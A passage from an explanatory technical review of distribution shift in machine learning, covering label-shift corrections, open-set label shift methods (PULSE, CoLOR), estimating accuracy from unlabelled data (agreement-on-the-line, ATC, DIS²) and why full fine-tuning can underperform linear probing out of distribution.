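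On tumour slides, BN-adapt with both corrections gained 12 points over the plain source-only model, with little extra computation. On satellite images, a source-only model with reweighting did best, and the corrections made DANN and CDANN considerably worse. Most of that drop came from the resampling. Using predictions that are wrong about 40% of the time to balance 62 categories probably introduces many mistakes.

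Reweighting a source-only model also lowered accuracy on three datasets in which the images change a great deal. One goes from photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art (50.5% to 48.2%), another from product pictures to art, clip art and everyday photographs (59.4% to 57.9%), and the third from computer renderings to real images (53.4% to 52.1%). This is what the opening example would lead us to expect, since an estimator with outdated error rates gives the wrong class mix. On the tabular data and the online comments, reweighting raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

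Three methods designed for changing class mixes also failed under severe shift, often scoring below the source-only classifier. IW-DANN and IW-CDANN estimate class weights during training and multiply the losses by them. With unlimited data this should match the two-step correction, but the earlier work on retraining had found that the effect of such weights fades in large networks. The third, SENTRY, makes the model more confident about an image if its predictions for several altered copies agree, and less confident if they disagree. Training was unstable, particularly without pretraining, and SENTRY averaged 66.1% on images, below the source-only model.

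SENTRY's developers had used smaller batches of data, so Garg and colleagues repeated one comparison with that batch size. In adapting from product pictures to everyday photographs, SENTRY beat FixMatch by 78.1% to 71.4% with the original class mix but lost by 65.3% to 75.5% at α = 0.5. A benchmark with a fixed class mix would have ranked SENTRY higher, even though FixMatch is the better choice for a user who expects the mix to change a lot.

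RLSbench still simulates the change in class mix, using random draws that are independent of how the images or records change. In an epidemic, the same events may alter both. Some of the other shifts are also artificial, such as frost or fog added to photographs. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that popular methods can fail than that the correction will work in a particular hospital.

### Corrections for pretrained models

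Better pretraining may matter more than the choice of adaptation method. *PAS* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which modern pretrained models without access to target data outperformed the leading adaptation methods. When adaptation started from a modern pretrained model, older methods did better than newer ones, but none was best in every case and some made results worse.

Correcting the class mix is harder for a general-purpose model because nobody knows its source class frequencies. Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, studied CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. They assumed that all classes were equally common in CLIP's training data and estimated the target mix with a version of EM. Average accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 66.0% to 67.3%. Their last step divides each probability by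 the estimated class share, whereas the Bayes correction with equal source frequencies multiplies by it. Dividing lowers the probability of the classes that CLIP predicts most often. The gain therefore probably comes from offsetting CLIP's bias toward certain classes, which helps on test sets with roughly equal classes but could hurt if a class really had become common.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user. They replaced the unknown source frequencies with Jev's average prediction on a development set, which needs no labels. They applied EM and measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Under simulated label shift, the correction reduced this error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment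 and 1.8 on hate speech. On three other datasets the effect was not statistically significant. Even without a shift, Jev's calibration error was 9.5 points on financial sentiment and 27.9 on hate speech, so most of the error did not come from label shift. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error far more. The texts within each class did not change in this test, which makes it easier than relaxed label shift.

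### When a new class appears

A new disease breaks the class-mix estimate in another way. Suppose that 10% of patients have the old illness and 20% have a new one, and that the diagnostic model flags half of the new cases. With its original error rates it flags

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

of patients. BBSE again returns 21%, about twice the true share of the old illness.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, studied this situation at Carnegie Mellon. They allow one class that is absent from the source, which may group several new categories together, but keep p(x|y) fixed for the known classes. With k known classes, the target is the mixture

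q(x) = Σ_{j≤k} q(y=j) p(x|y=j) + q(y=k+1) q(x|y=k+1)

The share and appearance of the new class are both unknown, so many combinations of the two can fit the same data. A solution can be unique only if some region of inputs never contains the new class and the known classes have linearly independent distributions there. Garg and colleagues call this *weak positivity* and prove that it is necessary but not sufficient, because two such regions can imply different class mixes.

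Either of two stronger conditions is enough. Under *strong positivity*, each known class has some inputs that no other class, including the new one, produces. Suppose a rash appears in 20% of people with one disease and in nobody else. If 2% of new patients have the rash, 10% must have the disease. Under *separability*, the new class never overlaps with any known class, and the known classes again have linearly independent distributions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives an example that suggests how separability can fail. A realistic picture of a person on an advertising board belongs to no known class but looks much like a pedestrian.

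The rash calculation suggests a simple way to estimate each known class's share of the target. The method takes inputs that the classifier assigns to the class with very high confidence, and compares how often they occur in the target and among source examples of that class. It then assigns whatever share remains after all known classes to the new one. This treats every known class as a *positive-unlabelled* problem, in which the learner has examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. However, the errors add up, so overestimating each of 20 known classes by one percentage point underestimates the new class by 20 points.

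The researchers' own method, PULSE, solves one such problem instead of k:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes.
2. Estimate the shares of the known classes relative to one another, ignoring the new class.
3. Resample the source to match those shares. The target is now a mixture of the resampled source and the new class.
4. Estimate the size of the new class and train a discriminator to separate it from the known ones. In each pass, leave out the target examples that look most like known classes, because a large network could otherwise memorise them as new.
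5. Multiply the discriminator's probability that an input is known by the reweighted probabilities from the first classifier.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text, cell data and medical images, with some classes left out of the source data. On CIFAR-10, PULSE was 86.1% accurate, against 83.6% for the class-by-class method and 70.4% for the best general open-set method. Its estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, PULSE was 63.4% accurate, against 36.3% for the class-by-class method. However, a plain discriminator between source and target estimated the new class's share better there, with an error of 4.6 points against 7.8 for PULSE. The new class made up 22% to 64% of the target, far more than one would expect early in an outbreak.

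In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) examined rarer new classes and also allowed the known ones to change. They prove that strong positivity is then not enough, because every algorithm does no better than chance in some cases that meet the condition. In the rash example, the calculation fails if the share of patients with a rash can change. Their method, CoLOR, relies on separability and requires that every known-class input in the target could also have occurred in the source. It searches for a rule that marks the most target data as new while marking no more than about 1% of the source.

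They tested both methods on a pretrained ResNet-50 image model, with indoor scenes as known classes and outdoor scenes as the new one. The new class made up about 7% of the target data. They scored detection by the probability that a random new image ranks as more novel than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance. PULSE scored 0.82 when the known classes stayed the same and 0.73 when the mix of scenes within them changed. CoLOR scored 1.00 and 0.98. On product reviews, with the pretrained language model RoBERTa, PULSE scored 0.63 and CoLOR 0.79.

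Pretraining made more difference to the known classes. A source-only classifier built on ResNet-50 labelled 72% of the shifted indoor scenes correctly, and one built on a large CLIP model labelled 97%. CoLOR raised these figures to 83% and 98%, so adaptation had little left to correct with the stronger pretrained model.

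## Predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels

Before relying on a model in a new setting, a user wants to know how accurate it will be there. The user can measure its accuracy on a labelled sample of the new data, but labels can be expensive, so several Carnegie Mellon researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a model's accuracy on shifted data cannot be predicted without labels unless further assumptions are made. In the earlier cough example, 1% of people are ill, and 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough. A model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate, and no rule based on coughing does better. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 11% to 18%. If this is because the illness has spread to 10% of patients,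 which is label shift, the model's accuracy falls to 90%. If the clinic is instead attracting more people with coughs, but coughing and non-coughing patients are each as likely to be ill as before, the shift is covariate shift and accuracy is still about 98%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so no method can predict the accuracy correctly in both.

### Accuracy on the line

Many real shifts are more regular than this argument allows. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy and often found a nearly straight line. The team, which included Raghunathan, worked at Berkeley, Stanford, Tel Aviv University and Toyota. On satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. On CIFAR-10.2, a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, it explained 99.7%, and logistic regression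 and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training or more training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

The line is straightest after a *probit* transformation:

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + b

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 98% to about 2.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise when each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud and the classifiers are linear. The probit of a classifier's accuracy is then the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. A shift that multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ multiplies this ratio by α/γ for every classifier, so the line has slope α/γ. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but this effect vanishes as the number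 of dimensions grows.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy does not always predict out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on tumour slides, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Even when ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related, fitting the line requires OOD labels, which the user does not have.

### Agreement on the line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and Kolter, all at Carnegie Mellon, found a way to estimate the line relating models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on shifted data, without labels for the shifted data. They measured *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, for hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 shifts. When the models' accuracies lay close to a line, their agreements also lay close to a line with nearly the same slope and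 intercept. When the accuracies did not form a line, the agreements did not either.

On satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and the agreement line had a slope of 0.954. Of the six shifts with strong linear fits in the main comparison, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference between the two slopes (0.768 against 0.839).

The agreement and accuracy lines need not match by definition, since two models that make identical mistakes on new data agree perfectly. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, often had straight agreement lines too, but with a different slope or intercept from their accuracy lines. Baek and colleagues leave the reason for the match open. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) derives equal slopes in a simplified mathematical model, but the intercepts can still differ.

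The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out, labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Apply the probit transformation to all these rates.
4. Fit a line to the agreements by least squares. If they do not lie close to a line, distrust the result.
5. Put each model's ID accuracy into the equation of the line and transform the result back into a percentage.

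Here is an example with invented numbers. Three models have ID accuracies of 92%, 88% and 82%. The three pairs agree on 90%, 85% and 80% of ID inputs, and on 77%, 70% and 65% of OOD inputs. After the transformation, the ID agreements are 1.28, 1.04 and 0.84 and the OOD agreements are 0.74, 0.52 and 0.39. The best line has slope 0.81 and intercept −0.30. For the first model,

0.81 × 1.41 − 0.30 ≈ 0.84, and Φ(0.84) ≈ 80%

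The same calculation gives 74% and 67% for the other two.

ALine-S uses a model's own OOD predictions only through the fitted line. The second algorithm, ALine-D, uses them directly. If both lines are the same, every pair of models h and h′ satisfies

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID)}

Every term on the right side is known. Each pair of models gives one equation, and with at least three models, least squares finds the OOD accuracies that best fit the equations. In the example, the estimated accuracies are 79%, 75% and 67%.

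A user who has only one model can save checkpoints during its training and compare them. With this approach, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of CIFAR-10, and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, a replication of the ImageNet photograph collection.

### Comparison with thresholded confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the main alternative, comes from Garg and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google and needs only one model. It sets a confidence threshold on held-out ID data so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 92% accurate, 92% of its ID predictions lie above the threshold. If only 80% of its predictions on the new data do, ATC estimates its accuracy there as 80%.

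Baek and colleagues compared the methods on the same models. The table shows the average error in percentage points. "Raw agreement" uses the OOD agreement itself as the accuracy estimate.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
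| Cell images | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Tumour slides | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D and ATC differ little on most shifts with a clear line, though ATC tends to be less accurate for models that perform badly. On tumour slides and wildlife photographs, which have no clear line, ALine-D still beat ATC, but averaging the model's confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on the wildlife photographs (4.46).

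ALine's more distinctive advantage is the check in step 4, which would have warned a user about both of these datasets, though not about CIFAR-10.2, where the agreements lie almost perfectly on a line with the wrong slope.

ATC has no such check, and its errors can be large. Garg and colleagues tested it on categories whose subtypes differed between training and testing, such as a class of animals represented by different breeds. On one such dataset the average error was 11.4 points, against 4.2 when the subtypes stayed the same. They also analysed a simple problem with one feature that always predicts the label and another that usually does. ATC's estimate is exact when only the second feature's reliability changes, but it is too high when the first feature's values move closer to the decision boundary.

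### A bound instead of an estimate

An accuracy estimator that is off by only a few points on average can still be dangerously wrong in some cases. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) of Carnegie Mellon found that earlier estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and by the most when the true accuracy is low. They therefore sought an upper limit on the model's error.

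Their method, DIS², trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. If even a classifier built for this purpose cannot disagree much on the target, the model is probably accurate there. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error of model h on source and target, and ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) for its rate of disagreement with critic h′. The bound is

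ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + [ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)] + sampling term

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model errs on 8% of source inputs and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The target error should be at most 8 + 30 − 3 = 35%, plus the sampling term. With 5,000 examples from each distribution, and allowing a 1% chance that the bound fails, that term is 4.8 points, so accuracy on the target should be at least 60%.

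The bound holds if, from source to target, the critic's disagreement with the model rises at least as much as the model's true error. This is plausible because the critic was built to disagree with the model and the true labels were not. However, Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. No one can prove it from unlabelled data, which is why the paper's title includes the word "almost".

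Across 11 image datasets, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases. ATC's predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases, whereas a method that erred equally often in both directions would do so in about 50%. However, the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC's estimate. With domain-adversarial training such as DANN, the bound held in only 75% of cases, because the critic cannot easily behave differently on source and target data when their features are similar.

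### Fine-tuned foundation models

Agreement between models is informative only if they make somewhat different mistakes. Networks trained from scratch usually do, but models fine-tuned briefly from the same pretrained network may remain too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), from Carnegie Mellon, tested three ways to make them differ: giving them different randomly initialized heads, changing the order of the training data, and training on different random subsets.

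Only random heads worked reliably. With the other two, models agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, so the agreement line lay close to the diagonal and the accuracy predicted from it hardly fell. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 72% for a true accuracy of 80% counts as a 10% error.

| Shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
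|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions on Wikipedia to Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions on Wikipedia to Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| One sentence-pair dataset (MNLI) to another (SNLI) | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The image models here were linear probes on CLIP, so changing a single layer's starting point was enough to make a large difference. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the three methods. It can also break the link between ID and OOD accuracy by distorting the pretrained features.

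Users can also combine models with different pretraining. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 all fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement between them followed the same line. On questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D's error was 3.6% and ATC's was 19.1%. ATC was better on ImageNetV2, by 3.0% to 8.4%. It also beat ALine-D on 11 of the 12 shifts that the researchers set aside because the agreements did not form a clear line. ALine-D's error on those shifts reached 74%. Switching to ATC is therefore usually sensible when the agreements do not form a clear line, although its errors on these shifts ranged from 6% to 43%.

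The method also failed on checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B that had not been fine-tuned. The researchers did not test it on long-form answers. Random heads are also not a natural option for most language models, which already have a head.

### What unlabelled data can certify

Later tests have been less favourable to these methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them, including ATC and agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most ranked performance well under synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the underlying accuracy line is not guaranteed either, since wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises.

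*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adapting models to the new data strengthens both the accuracy and agreement lines. But the method needs models that differ from each other, and newer models may differ less. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), pairs of 2026 models agreed with each other considerably more than pairs of 2024 models did. The 2026 models also agreed more with human readers, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that they share more mistakes.

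If a user knows that the shift is pure label shift or pure covariate shift, reweighting the labelled source data gives a valid estimate of accuracy. Without that knowledge, collecting more unlabelled data does not help, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also shows.

Past shifts suggest that an accuracy estimate is reasonable when the agreement line is straight, but a straight line does not guarantee it. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the models' predictions and agreement rates stay the same, but accuracy may drop sharply.

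A small labelled sample would show the drop in accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate on the new data, an accuracy estimate from 200 randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples would be off by about 2.3 percentage points on average, and by less than 5.5 points 95% of the time, regardless of how the data shifted.

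## Why full fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on shifted data

When OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy across many models, the model with the best ID accuracy should also have the best OOD accuracy. The results on satellite images in the opening example don't fit this pattern. A linear probe, which trains only the new head, was 7.4 points less accurate than full fine-tuning in North America but 4.6 points more accurate in Africa and Europe.

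Kumar and colleagues, all then at Stanford, found this reversal on most of the ten shifts they tested. They attribute it to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs, and the head fits the changed features but makes mistakes on other inputs. As a remedy, they tested training the head by linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Some practitioners already used this two-step method, but not to improve OOD accuracy.

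### Results on ten shifts

The team trained on six datasets, each with about 20,000 to more than a million images, and chose pretrained networks that suited the task, such as one pretrained on unlabelled satellite images for the satellite data. They tried several settings for each method, kept the one with the best ID accuracy and used OOD data only for the final test. The table gives percentage accuracy, ID first and OOD second. The averages also include a model trained on ImageNet and tested on four other collections.

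| Shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photograph collection | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to its replication, CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Living-17: animals, new subtypes | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30: objects and animals, new subtypes | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
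| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, paintings and clip art | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| Satellite images | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Average | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

Fine-tuning beat probing on only two OOD test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 (71.5% to 69.7%). Both are close replications of the ID data, so the shift is very small.

The average OOD gap of 6.9 points comes mainly from three large differences, and the median gap was about 4.5 points. Probing was more accurate by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on both ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also had lower ID accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 sketches may have been too small.

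Probing followed by fine-tuning had the best average on both measures, although on Entity-30 it was 0.9 points below plain probing, which is within the margin of error. Better ID accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain. Of two CIFAR-10 checkpoints with 97.2% ID accuracy, the one that started from a probed head reached 90.2% on STL, while the one from ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.8%.

### How a head and its features change together

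Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B turns an input into features and v is the head. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their targets, the gradient of the squared training loss with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2v (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ X

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, so that Xu = 0, then ∇_B L · u = 0 and training never changes the features Bu. Changes to the head v can still affect predictions along u, because the same v applies to every input.

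A model with two input numbers shows why this causes errors. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). Pretraining has supplied one feature, with weights B = (0.707, 0.707), and the head only has to multiply it by 1.41 to get the right answer. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1, and the head starts at v = 0.

Linear probing solves 0.707v = 1 and gets v = 1.41. The model is then also exact on the unseen input (0, 1).

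Fine-tuning changes v and the first feature weight, b₁, together. The second weight, b₂, stays at 0.707 because the training input has x₂ = 0. If training takes infinitely small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, then

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁ and db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right sides equal, so v² and b₁² always change by the same amount. The difference v² − b₁² therefore stays at its starting value of −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and the two conditions together give b₁ ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.88. The model is now exact on the training input, but on (0, 1) it predicts

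0.88 × 0.707 ≈ 0.62

instead of 1. The growth of b₁ allowed the head to stop at 0.88, which is too small for an input whose feature has not grown.

Stopping earlier would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 and the prediction on (0, 1) never exceeds 0.62. If v did reach 1.41, the fixed difference would put b₁ at 1.58, and the model would predict 2.24 on the training input. So the model must get at least one of the two inputs wrong. If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

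### The theorem

The main theorem extends this argument to many inputs and features. It assumes that the training inputs leave some directions uncovered and that OOD inputs extend into them. In the sizes that Kumar and colleagues have in mind, an input has perhaps 10,000 dimensions, the training data cover 5,000 of them, and the network computes 100 features. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts at random or at zero, the OOD error stays above a fixed floor at every moment of fine-tuning:

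√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

- L_ood is the average squared error on OOD inputs.
- σ_min(Σ) measures how far the OOD inputs extend in the direction in which they extend least.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the features use and the directions missing from training. Its cosine is zero, and the floor disappears, if some combination of features depends only on directions that the training data cover.
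- k is the number of features.
- φ is the starting error of the head. With v₀ for the starting head and v⋆ for the ideal one, φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.
- ‖w⋆‖ is the length of the true weight vector.
- ε is an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

The theorem requires at least three input dimensions, so the worked example needs a third input that has no effect. Here cos θ = 0.707, φ = 2, ‖w⋆‖ = 1.41 and ε = 0. If OOD inputs extend equally in all directions, the lower bound is 0.24. The actual root-mean-square error after fine-tuning is 0.38, so the bound holds with a margin of 0.14.

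The proof has two cases. If the head stays far from the ideal head, the model is wrong on the directions the training data doesn't cover, where the features are unchanged. If the head comes close to the ideal, the features of the training inputs must also have changed a lot, and the model is wrong on those.

The ε term has a minus sign, so worse features lower the floor, because an error in the features can cancel the error from fine-tuning. Suppose the pretrained weights in the example are (0.6, 0.8). Probing then predicts 1.33 on (0, 1) and fine-tuning predicts 0.73, which is slightly closer to 1. With weights of (0.8, 0.6), the predictions are 0.75 and 0.51, and probing is better again. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in practice, but they could not rule it out.

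They also prove that as the features approach perfection, probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On ID data, fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can adjust them to fit.

The theory supports the two-step remedy less firmly, so the case for probing first depends on experiments. The proof covers only perfect features, where probing alone already has no OOD error and the fine-tuning step does nothing. For imperfect features, the paper gives no upper bound on the error of either kind of fine-tuning.

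The theorem does not directly cover most fine-tuning of language models, including safety training, because φ measures a new head's starting error and these models usually keep their pretraining head. CLIP doesn't need a random head either. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting from the classifier it builds from class names, and a later method goes further by fine-tuning with the pretraining loss.

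### Tests in deep networks

If overfitting to the ID data were the only problem, stopping fine-tuning at the right moment would fix it. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison and chose both methods' settings by OOD accuracy, which a real user could not do. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so most of the gap remained. On the satellite images, however, fine-tuning rose to 40.2% and overtook probing, at 37.1%.

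A more direct test measures how far each image's features move during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved further, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. In the linear model, features in directions the training data doesn't cover do not move, but in this test the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. Real photographs of new subtypes evidently share most of their directions with the training images. Across five datasets and both kinds of fine-tuning, ID features moved further in nine of ten cases. The exception was again full fine-tuning on satellite images.

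Starting from a probed head reduced the movement much more. On Living-17 it fell by a factor of 17 to 19, to 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images. The reduction was roughly tenfold on satellite images and about a thousandfold on DomainNet, where full fine-tuning had also lost the most accuracy. Some of the reduction may come from smaller steps, because the best learning rate after probing tends to be lower.

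The theory also implies that fine-tuning should do better than a linear probe when the pretrained features are poor. The researchers tested this with an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. On Living-17, fine-tuning this network gave 96% accuracy in-distribution (ID) and 71% out-of-distribution (OOD), while probing gave 92% and 66%. A user with no OOD labels cannot easily tell whether the features are good enough for the new data, though low ID accuracy from a probe is a warning sign.

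Other ways of protecting the features also improved OOD accuracy. On Living-17, ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7% OOD in this comparison. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the head gave 80.4%, penalizing changes to the other weights gave 80.0%, and freezing the network while training a second one beside it gave 81.0%. Linear probing before fine-tuning did best, at 82.6%. With two CLIP networks, however, linear probing alone did slightly better OOD than the two-step method, at 78.6% versus 77.0% and 87.6% versus 86.1%.

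### Replications and the choice of optimizer

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated several of these comparisons with the same kinds of pretrained network. They found a larger OOD gap on Living-17, where fine-tuning reached 71.7%, probing 81.2% and the two steps combined 82.6%. On DomainNet, fine-tuning reached 45.2%, while both alternatives reached about 80%.

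On CIFAR-10, however, their results showed no benefit from probing first. Fine-tuning averaged 87.5% over STL and CIFAR-10.1, and the two-step method averaged 86.8%, compared with 87.4% and 92.1% in the original experiments. The features also changed more on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, even with a probed head. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that some tasks require the network to change a lot, and that keeping it near its probed solution is less useful for those tasks.

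The two-step method ranked first for accuracy on ID, OOD and artificially corrupted images, but full fine-tuning ranked first for OOD calibration and for accuracy on adversarial examples. On the shifted Living-17 images, the calibration error was 7.1 points with full fine-tuning and 12.6 with the two-step method. A hospital that acts on a model's confidence scores might reasonably care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

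To explain these results, Trivedi and colleagues point to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label. They trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs, which determined the label, paired with handwritten digits that usually matched it. They then tested the models on STL photographs paired with random digits. When 95% of the training pairs matched, accuracy was 60.2% after full fine-tuning, 79.1% after probing, and 84.2% after probing followed by fine-tuning. When all the pairs matched, the figures were 27.0%, 77.0% and 75.5%. Full fine-tuning had largely replaced the pretrained features with ones that recognize digits. Useful features are lost here, as in the linear theorem, but the cause is a shortcut in the training data, which the theorem does not cover.

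The researchers then made the probing step harder, for instance by disturbing the features so that the head could not rely on a few simple ones. The best version raised the two-step method's average OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0%, but made little difference on the other two datasets.

A more serious complication is the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. AdamW also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with consistently large gradients move less than they would under SGD. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared the two optimizers on five distribution shifts. The table shows average OOD accuracy for a CLIP vision transformer, on which a linear probe reached 71.5%.

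| Method | SGD | AdamW | SGD with the first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 75.0 | 75.7 | 77.5 |

With SGD, fine-tuning again did worse than linear probing, and probing first fixed this. With AdamW, ordinary fine-tuning beat the probe by 4.5 points, and probing first added nothing. The researchers traced the difference to the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the parameters but had much larger gradients than the other layers, so SGD changed it too much. Freezing that layer closed almost the whole gap between the optimizers, even with a randomly initialized head. For a larger CLIP model, switching from SGD to AdamW raised OOD accuracy from 66.8% to 82.2%.

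A random head is therefore only one of the ways fine-tuning can damage pretrained features. Part of the original gap may also come from the choice of optimizer. On DomainNet, fine-tuning with SGD averaged 72.8%, with a margin of error of 18 points, while fine-tuning with AdamW reached 89.2% and the linear probe 89.1%. The original DomainNet experiment used a different CLIP network, so these results don't establish how much of its 24-point gap came from the optimizer.

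How the probe compares with fine-tuning using AdamW also varies by dataset. The probe was still more accurate on Living-17 (86.2% to 82.8%). It was much less accurate on a different split of the satellite data (29.0% to 40.7%), but there it was also far behind on ID images (47.2% to 70.1%). CLIP's features apparently suit satellite images poorly, and in that case the theory gives no reason to prefer a probe.

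### When probing first is not enough

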